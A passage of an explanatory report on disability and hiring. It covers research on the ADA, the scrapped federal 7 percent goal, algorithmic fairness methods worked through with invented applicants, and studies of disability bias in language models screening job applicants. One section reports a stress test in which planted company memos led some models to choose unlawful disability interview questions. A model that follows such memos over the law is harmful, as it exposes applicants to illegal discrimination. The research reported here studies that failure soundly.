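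If accommodation makes disabled workers more expensive to employ, a law that requires it could discourage employers from hiring them. The risk of being sued for firing a disabled worker could do the same, though the risk of being sued for refusing to hire one should encourage hiring. The ADA's employment rules took effect in 1992 for employers with at least 25 workers and in 1994 for those with 15 to 24, and economists have disagreed about their overall effect ever since.

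The first major studies were discouraging. *The Wage and Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act* (DeLeire, 2000) found that the employment rate of disabled men was on average 7.2 percentage points lower after the law passed than before. *Consequences of Employment Protection?* (Acemoglu and Angrist, 2001) found a sharp drop in employment among disabled men of all working ages and disabled women under 40. Growth in disability benefits did not seem to explain the whole drop. It was larger in medium-sized firms than in small ones, many of which were exempt, and larger in states with more ADA complaints. Both patterns suggest the law was partly responsible.

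Later researchers questioned who was counted as disabled. Acemoglu and Angrist identified disabled people by a survey question about whether a health problem limits their work, and a successful accommodation can change the answer. Suppose 40 of 100 disabled people have jobs. Ten of the 40 then get accommodations and stop reporting that their health limits their work. Now 30 of the 90 people still counted as disabled have jobs, so the measured employment rate falls from 40 to 33 percent although nobody has lost a job.

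*Employment of People with Disabilities Following the ADA* (Kruse and Schur, 2003) found that employment rose or fell depending on how disability was defined. *A Closer Look at the Employment Impact of the Americans with Disabilities Act* (Hotchkiss, 2004) attributed the apparent decline largely to people outside the labor force increasingly describing themselves as disabled.

Jolls and Prescott (2004), in *Disaggregating Employment Protection*, compared states by the laws they had before the ADA. They concluded that the accommodation requirement reduced disabled people's employment soon after the law took effect, but that other factors may explain the later decline. This is probably the best evidence that the cost of accommodation can discourage hiring, at least while a requirement is new.

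Other evidence suggests that legal protection can help. Employment of disabled people rose after California broadened its definition of disability in 2001, according to *Expanding Employment Discrimination Protections for Individuals with Disabilities* (Button, 2018). *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (Ameri, Schur and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment covering 6,016 advertised accounting jobs, in which disclosing a disability reduced employers' responses by 26 percent. The gap was concentrated among private employers with fewer than 15 workers, which the ADA does not cover. Small employers differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

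The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that the ADA either raised or lowered employment over the long run. It also concerns the law as a whole, and offering a spoken version of a test usually costs much less than adapting a workplace. Even the most pessimistic estimates are therefore of little use for estimating the cost of fairer testing.

### The 7 percent goal

Many countries add group targets to individual rights. Germany, for example, requires employers with at least 20 workers to fill 5 percent of their jobs with severely disabled people or pay a levy. The United States adopted a milder version in 2013, a goal that disabled people make up 7 percent of each job group at a federal contractor.

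Contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000 had to make the annual comparison with the goal. A contractor below 7 percent had to look for barriers and plan how to correct any it found. Missing the goal was not itself a violation, and the rules prohibited quotas. But the U.S. Department of Labor issued more than 75 violations from fiscal year 2020 onwards to contractors that failed to do the analysis or to act on a shortfall.

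It was sensible not to punish a shortfall automatically, because chance alone can cause one. An employer that fills 20 jobs at random from a pool in which 7 percent of people are disabled has a 59 percent chance of hiring fewer than two disabled people, which would put it below the goal.

The goal was easier to reconcile with individual assessment than a quota would have been. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, finds two rules in the American legal idea of individual treatment. The first forbids inferences about people from their membership in a protected group, and the second forbids treating people differently to make groups more equal. Searching for barriers after a shortfall breaks neither rule, while hiring someone to fill a quota could break the second. The second rule has less force for disability, because the ADA gives non-disabled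 people no claim when an employer favours a disabled applicant.

The EU's Court of Justice has tried to combine group preferences with individual assessment in sex discrimination cases. *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Poe and El Mestari, 2024) explains that the court accepted priority for equally qualified women only if each male candidate received an objective assessment that could override the priority. The paper argues that adjusting a hiring model until groups have similar selection rates works like a quota. Scholars disagree about whether the court would apply the same limits to other characteristics.

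The Department abolished the goal in a rule published on August 21, 2026, according to Thompson Coburn's *OFCCP Finalizes Changes to Federal Contractor Obligations for Individuals with Disabilities* (2026). The Department objected to the questions about disability that the goal required. It also argued that the statute did not require the goal and that contractors might treat it as a quota. The goal also relied on job groups defined under an executive order that President Trump had revoked. One lawyer commenting on the proposal thought it made little sense to apply the same percentage to every kind of job. A disabled commenter called the process a "box-checking exercise" that left the real barriers in place.

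In *On Labor Day, AAPD Strongly Condemns Department of Labor Actions*, a statement from the American Association of People with Disabilities, Davidson (2026) accused the government of removing tools that gave disabled workers equal opportunity. Contractors still have a general duty to take affirmative action. A lawyer explains in Federal News Network's *Many of the disability compliance measures federal contractors rely on are going* (2026) that the government could not abolish this duty by regulation because the statute imposes it.

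The government now does little to check whether contractors fulfil that duty. Newhouse (2026), in *Labor has mostly stopped checking whether federal contractors are following disability rules*, reports a watchdog's finding that the responsible office has no plans to restart routine audits. Without them, enforcement depends more on disabled workers recognising violations and complaining.

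## Fairness definitions that look below the group

If enforcement depends on applicants noticing that a tool has misjudged them, tools that misjudge fewer people would be valuable. Since 2011, computer scientists have proposed fairness definitions that protect individuals, or groups much smaller than "disabled applicants". Most of these definitions come with an algorithm for training or correcting a model.

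Four invented applicants for a job that requires a good memory show what these methods can do. Fay is the blind applicant from the EEOC's example. The employer uses only the visual memory game, but the table also gives the score each applicant would get on a spoken test.

| Applicant | Game score | Spoken test score |
|---|---|---|
| Fay, blind | 0 | 95 |
| Gus, blind | 0 | 30 |
| Hana, sighted | 95 | 95 |
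| Ivan, sighted | 30 | 30 |

An employer that knew everything in the table would choose Fay and Hana. The employer's model receives only the game scores, although some of the methods also need a record of who is blind.

### Similar people, similar outcomes

The best-known definition is individual fairness, from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It requires an employer to give similar chances to any two people who are similar for the task at hand. A classifier *M* assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and *d* is the distance between two people:

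*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), for every pair of people *x* and *y*

*D* measures how much the two people's chances differ. If the only outcomes are selection and rejection, a natural choice for *D* is the difference between their selection probabilities. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 can then have selection probabilities at most 10 percentage points apart.

To apply the definition, the employer states how much it would lose by selecting or rejecting each person. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then finds the selection probabilities that minimise the expected loss while satisfying the condition for every pair of people. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same chance of selection satisfies the condition.

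Individual fairness limits the gap between two people's chances of being selected, but it does not determine how high either chance should be. Suppose the distance between Fay and Hana is 0.1, so their chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The employer is considering only these two, and expects to gain 3 units by hiring Hana and lose 2 by hiring Fay. Its best policy that meets the condition is to select Hana for certain and Fay with a probability of 90 percent. If it expects to lose 4 units by hiring Fay, the best policy that meets the condition gives Hana a 10 percent chance and Fay none.

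The result also depends heavily on how the distance is measured. If the distance is the difference in game scores divided by 100, Fay and Hana are 0.95 apart, so the employer may select Hana for certain and give Fay a 5 percent chance. Fay and Gus are zero apart, so the employer must treat them identically. If the distance is based on the spoken scores instead, Fay and Hana must have the same chance, and the employer may prefer Fay to Gus.

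Dwork and colleagues also found that individual fairness leads to similar selection rates for two groups only if the groups are close together, meaning that members of one can be matched with members of the other at a small average distance. Blind and sighted applicants are far apart in game scores, so an individually fair tool could reject every blind applicant.

Dwork and colleagues call the choice of distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Disabled people's organisations could then at least object to a distance based on a visual game. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes another proposal, by the computer scientist Christina Ilvento, to use a human arbiter. An arbiter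 who knew that Fay was blind would realise that 0.95 was the wrong distance, but would have to test her memory in some other way to find the right one.

Trewin sees this approach as an advantage for disability because an auditor can compare the outcomes of similar applicants without knowing who is disabled. Trewin suggests measuring the distance between applicants by relevant experience and test scores, but warns against using attributes that a disability affects, such as the time someone takes to finish a test. The same warning applies to test scores if the test is inaccessible.

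Even with a good distance, an employer cannot guarantee the condition for every pair of future applicants by checking a sample of past ones. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) explains that no method based on sampling can do so, and proposes a weaker condition that holds on average over many identifiable sets of pairs. Because this condition also relies on averages, a system could meet it and still treat Fay very differently from a similar applicant.

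### Checking many subgroups at once

Subgroup fairness keeps the statistical approach but applies it to a very large number of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of the problem that subgroup fairness addresses. In a population divided equally by race and sex, a tool selects every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. The selection rate is 50 percent for men, women, Black people and white people, yet the tool rejects every Black woman and every white man.

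Kearns and colleagues therefore set a limit for every subgroup *g* that a simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes:

share of *g* in the population × |overall selection rate − selection rate of *g*| ≤ γ

The exclusion of all eight screen-reader users passed under this weighting by size. Kearns and colleagues weight by size because nobody can estimate the selection rate of a tiny group precisely. They also restrict which subgroups count, because otherwise an auditor could fail any imperfect tool by defining a subgroup afterwards as the people the tool got wrong.

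With an overall selection rate of 50 percent and a tolerance γ of 0.01, a tool can reject everyone in any subgroup that makes up less than 2 percent of applicants and still meet the definition. A tighter tolerance would protect smaller subgroups, but the data required grows roughly with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times tighter needs about a hundred times as many applicants.

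The training method is a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. In each round, the Learner chooses a classifier that makes few errors and avoids the penalties imposed so far. The Auditor then searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap and adds a penalty for it. After many rounds, the employer uses a random mixture of the Learner's classifiers. Kearns and colleagues proved that one version of the game gets close to the most accurate fair mixture in a reasonable number of rounds if both algorithms can solve their search problems.

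Kearns and colleagues proved that, under the complexity assumptions standard at the time, no algorithm for the Auditor can always find an unfairly treated subgroup quickly, even among subgroups defined by simple rules. Ordinary machine-learning methods often succeed anyway. The researchers used a simpler version of the game to train useful classifiers on a dataset about communities and crime. These classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes.

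The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in later experiments, common methods for making models fair often satisfied fairness constraints for broad groups but violated them for combinations of those groups.

The Auditor could help Fay only if it had a record of who is blind and there were enough blind applicants for the weighted gap to exceed the tolerance. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants are blind, the game gives them all zero, and the overall selection rate stays at 50 percent. The Learner can satisfy a tolerance of 0.01 by selecting 5 of the 30, since 0.03 × (0.50 − 0.167) = 0.01. If nothing else in their applications reveals who has a good memory, the Learner has to choose the 5 more or less at random, so Fay and Gus each have a one-in-six chance.

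### Correcting scores within subgroups

Calibration requires a score of 0.8 to mean an 80 percent chance of being qualified. A model can satisfy this for a group by giving everyone in it the group's average, which is unfair to its best-qualified members. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a stronger condition, multicalibration. For every subgroup *S* in a large collection and every score *v*:

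|*v* − average true probability among members of *S* with score *v*| ≤ α

Multicalibration allows exceptions for a small fraction of each subgroup in a collection. The collection can include any sufficiently large subgroup that a simple calculation can identify from the data, such as people who share a combination of four attributes. Those attributes need not be protected, so a multicalibrated model can sometimes help disabled people even when the data doesn't record who is disabled.

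The algorithm makes repeated corrections:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
2. Take the members of one subgroup who currently have about the same score, and compare their average score with the share who succeeded.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all of those scores by the difference.
4. Continue with other subgroups and scores until no large difference remains.

Each correction brings the scores closer overall to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end. An employer can also apply the corrections to an existing model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this reduces accuracy by almost nothing, and that any large change in the scores must improve them.

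Suppose an employer tries the memory game on its existing staff and trains a model that gives 0.1 to anyone with a game score below 20. Of the blind employees in that range, 40 percent do their jobs well, so the algorithm adds 0.3, and Fay and Gus both receive 0.4. That is the right average for blind people with low game scores, but the employer still rejects Fay if the cut-off is 0.5.

Other information about Fay could raise her score. Suppose she used to work as an interpreter, and 70 percent of the employees with low game scores and similar experience do well. If the collection includes that subgroup, the algorithm could raise her score to 0.7 while leaving Gus at about 0.4 or below. This is the most promising of the predictive methods for Fay, but it requires data about enough people like her. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of examples needed, which grows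 by a factor of about 32 when the smallest protected subgroup is a tenth as large.

The outcomes in the data also have to be fair measures of ability. If the blind employees worked without the accommodations they needed and only 10 percent did well, a score of 0.1 would match the records and the algorithm would not correct it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration does not address unfair data, and they acknowledge that the available attributes may be too limited to identify a group's qualified members.

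### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, so a group that supplies 1 percent of the data has little influence on the result. The problem can grow over time, because people whom a service treats badly may stop using it, which leaves less of their data for the next round of training.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, try to protect such groups without knowing who belongs to them. They train the model to do well even if someone reweights the training examples to make it look as bad as possible, within a limit. The limit depends on the share α of the smallest group to protect:

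*r* = (1/α − 1)²

The resulting worst-case error is at least as high as the average error of any group of that size or larger, so reducing it protects all of them. In practice, the algorithm picks a threshold η and minimises the average of:

[max(0, error − η)]²

This ignores examples the model already handles well and gives the most weight to those it handles worst. The algorithm then tries different thresholds. It needs only ordinary training data and a lower bound on α.

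Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained models on about 366,000 tweets in African American English and Standard American English, then collected ratings from 1,000 online participants. For African American English, they estimated that the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the software from 70 to 85 percent. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

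Speech recognition could benefit in the same way. Developers already have correct transcripts for their training recordings, so the algorithm can detect large errors on a deaf speaker's recordings and give them more weight, even if the data doesn't label the speaker as deaf.

The method helps Fay much less. An employer that rejects her never observes how well she would have worked, so her rejection does not appear in the data as an error. If the employer hired her and she did well, training would give her example more weight, but the model could raise her prediction only by raising it for everyone with a game score of zero.

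The method is also fragile when a group is very small. The limit *r* is 16 for a group that makes up a fifth of the data, but about 110,000 for one that makes up 0.3 percent. With a limit that large, training may concentrate on the few examples with the largest errors. If 1 percent of the performance records are wrong, training could focus on those records instead of on the blind employees.

Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, and they recognise that noisy data can be mistaken for a minority group. Trewin notes that developers often make the opposite mistake by discarding data from people with unusual disabilities as noise.

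### What a better prediction cannot supply

If a model receives only a game score and a record of blindness, Fay and Gus have identical inputs, so any such model must give them the same prediction:

*f*(score 0, blind) = *f*(score 0, blind)

The predictive methods can change this number, but they cannot make it high for Fay and low for Gus, and neither can a larger model or more training data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define the "true" probability that their method approximates as the probability given the information available to the algorithm. Even a predictor that matched this probability exactly would give Fay the average for blind people with her score.

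A spoken test immediately distinguishes Fay from Gus. It changes what the employer measures, replacing X(standard) with X(accommodated) in the potential-outcome notation. The predictive methods change only what the employer concludes from a given measurement.

Adding information about each person, such as Fay's experience as an interpreter, is a sensible partial remedy. But someone applying for a first job may have no such experience, and her best evidence would be a test she is able to take. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that fairness is a causal question, so methods that rely on observed data can control only limited aspects of it.

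### A right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a generally accurate rule fits a particular person. Before making a harmful decision about someone based on the rule, the decision-maker must take enough care to rule out the possibility that the person is an exception. The greater the possible harm, the more certain the decision-maker has to be.

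They compare this with the law on death sentences. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence. Cen and Raghavan propose to judge a data-driven rule by three factors:

- Individualization is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account.
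- Uncertainty is how unsure the prediction remains, either because information is missing or because the outcome is inherently unpredictable.
- Harm is how badly the decision could affect the person.

These factors can conflict, because adding details makes a rule more individual but may leave fewer comparable people to learn from. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a medical model that receives a patient's height and weight for every year of her life. The data could contain hardly anyone with a similar history. The same could happen with a detailed description of an uncommon disability.

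Someone can invoke the right without proving that the rule made a mistake. A defendant denied bail can't prove that he would have come to court, because he never had the chance. Similarly, Fay can't show how she would have done in a job she didn't get. Under Cen and Raghavan's proposal, she could instead argue that the employer had no good reason to think the game's results applied to a blind person.

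This comes much closer to disability law than the predictive methods do. The decision-maker has to consider whether the rule fits before it harms someone, so less depends on the applicant knowing that something went wrong. Cen and Raghavan, like Binns, point out that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs, whereas a person can consider a new fact.

The proposal also differs from the ADA. It lets a decision-maker consider a case only briefly if the possible harm is low, so an employer could argue that one rejection among many applications is a minor harm. The ADA does not require a disabled applicant to show that losing a particular job would be serious. Cen and Raghavan also focus on whether to apply a rule, while the ADA can require an employer to provide another test. They set no numerical threshold for how certain the employer must be.

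### Referring uncertain cases to people

Checking every rejected applicant for possible exceptions would be expensive, so an employer might let the model decide the clear cases and refer the rest to a recruiter. Under a rule the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970, the model refers a case if the chance of a wrong decision is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the recruiter reviews every applicant with a predicted chance of success between 10 and 90 percent.

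The employer needs calibrated predictions, an estimate of both costs, and enough staff to handle the referrals. The rule works well for applicants about whom the model is unsure, but a model can be very confident and wrong about someone who differs from the people in its training data. Nearly everyone in that data with a game score of zero was sighted and had a poor memory, so the model might give Fay a 2 percent chance and reject her automatically.

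Multicalibration could help Fay, even though it did not get her the job. If it raised her score from 0.02 to 0.4, a system using Chow's rule would refer her to the recruiter, who could offer a spoken test. The employer would still need enough data on blind employees to correct her score.

It could also refer applicants for reasons unrelated to the prediction. One good rule would be to offer another format to anyone whose game recorded no valid moves. That would include Fay, without identifying her as blind, and a sighted applicant whose internet connection failed. It would miss someone with low vision who struggled through the game and scored 40, so the employer still needs to tell all applicants what the game measures and how to request an alternative.

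### Rejection by every system

An employer that considers one rejection a minor harm may be overlooking what happens elsewhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study outcome homogenization, in which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by comparing how often people fail everywhere with how often that would happen if the failures were independent:

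*H* = share of people who fail everywhere ÷ (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × … × failure rate *k*)

If three employers each reject 60 percent of the same applicants independently, about 22 percent will get three rejections (0.6³ = 0.216). If all three use the same tool with the same cut-off, 60 percent will get three rejections, so *H* is 0.60 ÷ 0.216, or about 2.8. A value of 1 means that universal failure is no more common than expected by chance.

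Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing data makes models fail the same people. In one experiment, they trained models on US census data to predict employment, income and health insurance. Models trained on the same people generally had more failures in common than models trained on different people from the same population. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing group averages could miss it.

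A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Sharing one had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of faces, models built on the same foundation model shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch. None of these experiments used real hiring decisions.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) has since provided evidence from real applicants who took pymetrics' tests. In 42 cases, multiple companies used the same model, so an applicant it rejected for one company was also rejected for the others. Applicants would need to submit 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the rate of rejection everywhere was very close to what independent decisions would produce.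 This suggests that the higher chance of being rejected everywhere in the pymetrics data comes from the shared models.

Neither 10 nor 25 applications would be enough for Fay if every employer used a visual game. The employers would all reject her even if they used different games from different vendors, because the games share a format she cannot use.

Homogenization is an attractive measure for disability because it requires no record of who is disabled. However, it requires linking each person's results across employers, which is difficult for an outside auditor, and it is useful for very small groups only when it covers many employers. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same employers, and each employer rejects all 3 blind applicants and, independently, half of the others. With two employers, about 249 of the other applicants would also be rejected everywhere, but with ten, only about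 one would be.

| Employers | Sighted people rejected everywhere, on average | Blind people rejected everywhere | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 3 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 3 | about 3,000 |

With five employers, the 3 blind applicants are hard to notice among the 31 sighted people rejected everywhere by chance. With 20, the blind applicants are almost certainly the only people every employer rejects. Real data would be less clear, because unqualified people are also rejected everywhere. As Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, rejecting someone from every job can be justified. The measure can identify people whose rejections should be investigated, but it can't show that a disability caused those rejections.

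*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared tool shuts people out of all jobs. If every firm ranks applicants the same way and hires the best one still available, the next firm may hire someone the first passed over. The number of people without jobs can be the same as when firms use different tools, although they are likely to be different people. This argument is reasonable for an applicant in the middle of the ranking. But if 100 people compete for 60 jobs and Fay is last on a list that every firm uses, she will get none of them.

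Firms may also have reasons to depart from a shared ranking. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies whether outcomes become less uniform when firms choose strategically whom to interview. A firm might avoid the top candidates, for example, because it expects competitors to pursue them. That could help people just below the top, but a firm working down the list would still reach Fay last. A firm that offered her a spoken test would have a reason to move her up.

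## Language models that screen job applicants

Employers use language models, which are software trained on large amounts of text to produce text, to screen résumés, rank candidates and prepare interviews. An employer could misjudge Fay's memory without ever learning that she was blind, but when an application mentions a disability, the mention itself may change a language model's answer.

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it included disability-related awards. Instructions to be fair reduced the bias. GPT-4 is now an old model, but later researchers have used the same basic design, changing the disability information in an application and checking whether the model's answer changes.

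### 29 models and 177 occupations

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 fictional candidates from public data on skills, education and experience. They wrote every résumé in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders, two races (Black and white) and two disability statuses. Each model then had to choose one candidate from each of 400 pairs of résumés per occupation.

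The two candidates in a pair had different qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

log[P(select A) ÷ P(select B)] = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

Each qualification has a weight, and so do gender, race and disability. Twenty of the models had gone through alignment training, which adapts a model to instructions, human preferences and norms. For these models together, the weight on disability was −0.066. If two candidates differ only in disability, the ratio of their chances is e^−0.066, or 0.94, so the models select the disabled candidate about 6 percent less often. Half a year less education would lower a candidate's chances by about as much. The same models selected women 13 percent more often than men, and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones.

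Human employers have shown much more bias against disabled applicants than the models did. In a review of 169 experiments from 2005 to 2020 that sent employers matched fictional applications, disabled applicants received 41 percent fewer positive responses than applicants without disabilities. The comparison is rough, because an employer can reply to both applicants or neither, whereas the models had to pick one. But even the 26 percent gap in the field experiment on accounting jobs is four times the models' average.

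That average is a poor guide to any particular model. Every aligned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but some models penalised disabled candidates while others favoured them. The largest effect came from Olmo-3-7B, a small model from the research institute AI2, but the overall pattern held when the researchers left it out. An employer would have to test its own model to find out whether it penalises or favours disabled candidates.

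The penalty also depended on the job and the résumé. It was about 4 percent in the occupations with the smallest share of disabled workers and 9 percent in those with the largest. The models chose the disabled candidate 7 percent less often when both candidates had work experience and 11 percent less often when neither did, so a disabled person applying for a first job would face a larger penalty.

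### Before and after alignment training

Developers first train a model on general text and then align it. Wang, Shen and Thaler could also test the pre-alignment versions of ten of the aligned models. The table shows their regression weights converted into how much more or less often a model selects one of two otherwise identical candidates.

| Difference between the candidates | Before alignment training | After |
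|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black instead of white | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled instead of non-disabled | 3% less often | 8% less often |
| One more year of education | 2% more often | 10% more often |

On the regression scale, alignment training raised the advantage for women by 396 percent and for Black candidates by 413 percent, and worsened the disability penalty by 152 percent. The penalty became about two and a half times as large. (It is 8 percent here and 6 percent above because these are only ten of the twenty aligned models.)

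Alignment training increased the disability penalty by 152 percent, but it increased the weight on every qualification by more, between 235 and 352 percent. Before training, the models chose almost at random and gave little weight to anything on a résumé. Relative to the weight on education, the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 1.6 years of schooling to 0.9. However, a disabled applicant competing with an equally qualified person is worse off after training, because the absolute penalty is larger. Greater sensitivity to résumés in general also doesn't easily explain why the same training helped women and Black candidates but hurt disabled ones.

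### Disability in the training data

Olmo-3 is the only model family in the study with fully open training data, so the researchers looked there for an explanation. They used other language models to classify 110,295 conversations about safety, roughly 5 percent of the examples in one of Olmo-3's alignment datasets. Disability came up in 4.6 percent of them, compared with 5.8 percent for gender and 5.1 percent for race. The difference was larger in conversations that advocated a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34 percent less often than gender and 40 percent less often than race.

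They also changed one candidate's label from non-disabled to disabled and measured how far this pushed Olmo-3-32B towards choosing that candidate at each stage of its internal processing. At the last stage, alignment training had shifted the effect slightly against disabled candidates and substantially in favour of women and Black candidates.

The shortage of training data is a plausible cause of the penalty, but Wang, Shen and Thaler did not check this by retraining a model on more balanced data. If conversations about equality produced the advantages for women and Black candidates, adding as many about disability could make a model favor anyone who reports a disability. It would still not train the model to detect that an applicant can't use the test.

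### What "reports a disability" can show

Every résumé had a standard block listing the candidate's gender, race and right to work, along with either "reports a disability" or "reports no disability", but no résumé named a condition.

A label this broad can measure how disclosure itself affects a model's output. If the candidates are otherwise identical, the model has no information that could justify a penalty. But the label combines blindness, diabetes and depression, so an average of 6 percent could hide a severe penalty for one condition and none for another. The label also can't be used to measure how a model treats someone who doesn't disclose a disability that has left a gap in her employment.

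The experiment also includes nothing that an accommodation could change. Its résumés state each candidate's skills correctly, whereas the memory game mismeasures Fay's. A model with no disability penalty would still reject her if it received her game score.

The result for disabled candidates also depends on which résumés theirs are compared with. Few people state on a résumé that they are not disabled, and a model might reward that statement as well as penalise a statement that the candidate is disabled. Adding a résumé that does not mention disability helps to separate the two effects.

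### Declining to answer

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave five models three profiles with the same name, race and gender, and told the models that the candidates had similar qualifications. One candidate reported a current or past disability, one reported none, and one did not want to answer. These are essentially the choices on the form that federal contractors used to give applicants. The experiment covered 16 occupations and about 102,000 trials.

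All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. Declining to answer was therefore not a reliable way to avoid the penalty.

When Kamruzzaman and Kim asked for reasons, the models' answers often included the assumption that a disabled person would need accommodations or struggle to adapt. Mistral wrote that one candidate's lack of a disability suggested he had built a career "without needing accommodations". A model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice, but an employer who relied on this one would count a possible need for accommodation against an applicant.

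The experiment probably exaggerates how often disclosure would decide a real application. If three candidates are otherwise identical and the model must pick one, even a slight bias can determine every choice. The models were also small or inexpensive ones from 2024. Still, an employer can easily avoid this particular problem by never giving the model applicants' answers to a disclosure form.

### What models write about disabled candidates

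*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studied models' language instead of their choices. The researchers had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. Most of the candidates were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many profiles also gave a gender, nationality or caste. The researchers defined eight kinds of harmful remark, such as treating a candidate as less capable or valuing them mainly for diversity. They used a language model, checked against their own labels, to find these remarks.

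At least one such remark appeared in 99.7 percent of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3 percent of those about candidates with no stated identity. The remarks varied by disability. The models more often presented technology as the way to make a blind candidate acceptable, and more often credited autistic candidates with extraordinary concentration. Four standard moderation tools flagged none of these remarks.

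The 99.7 percent figure doesn't measure hiring discrimination, because the researchers didn't count whom the managers hired. The prompt also made disability prominent by giving the managers little else to discuss. More importantly, some of the remarks resemble what a good employer might say. One category covers offering help without evidence that the candidate wants it, such as when a manager suggests assistive technology and an assistant. Presuming that someone needs an assistant is patronising, but a model trained only to avoid such remarks might also stop mentioning accommodation. A better rule would be to ask the candidate which change, if any, would help with the hiring process.

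### Tests from 2026

Other hiring tests from 2026 each cover only part of the problem. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested gender and race but not disability. Five models estimated salaries 1 to 3 percent higher for men than for women with the same work history, partly because the résumés described men and women in different words. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that models preferred women when choosing whom to hire. A model's bias can therefore differ between tasks, and the 6 percent disability penalty may not apply when a model scores an interview or suggests a salary.

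*Monocultural Biases* (2026) concludes that correlated biases in language models make some groups more likely than others to be rejected by every employer's system. Because models differ in how they assess disability, a disabled applicant might do better with a second employer that uses a different model.

Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, come closest to disability law. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200. Fifty of the questions were unlawful under federal rules, 15 of them because they concerned disability. When the prompt described only the job, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6 percent of any model's selections. The researchers then added memos, such as a company policy requiring managers to ask about personal matters. With that policy, the unlawful share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's selections rose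 from zero to 63 percent, while Opus 4.7's stayed close to zero. The share for human resources professionals rose from 1 to 12 percent. Detailed instructions to follow the law greatly reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

One of the questions the models chose most often under pressure was whether the applicant needed reasonable accommodation to perform the job. They chose it almost twice as often as a direct question about having a disability. Before making an offer, an employer may generally ask about accommodation only for the hiring process, even if asking about the job itself sounds considerate. A model meant to help disabled applicants has to distinguish between these two kinds of accommodation question.

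Applicants also ask language models for advice. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), people with experience of disability judged three models' replies to 175 prompts, about half of them ordinary questions and the rest designed to provoke harm. Across all prompts, 37 percent of replies concerning vision were harmful, compared with 17.5 percent of those concerning learning disabilities and neurodiversity. Among ordinary questions, one of the worst categories was lost social and economic opportunities, where 30 percent of replies were harmful. This category includes discouraging people from seeking accommodation or asserting their rights. It had only 16 prompts, and the judges initially disagreed about more than a quarter of all replies, so the percentages are approximate.

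### Three targets for training

A developer who wants a model to treat disabled applicants fairly has to decide what behaviour to reward. One option is to ignore disability, so that mentioning it never changes the output:

output(application, disability mentioned) = output(application, disability not mentioned)

Another is to equalise the selection rates of disabled and non-disabled applicants.

The third is to recognise when part of the hiring process may be a barrier for this applicant, and to offer an accommodation or pass the request to someone who can.

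An invented exchange shows how they differ. Kai applies for a job answering customers' emails. The employer's chatbot invites him to a recorded video interview that allows 90 seconds per answer. Software will then transcribe and score what he says. Kai writes back that he has a stammer and asks whether the limit is fixed.

| Target | What the chatbot replies | What happens to Kai |
|---|---|---|
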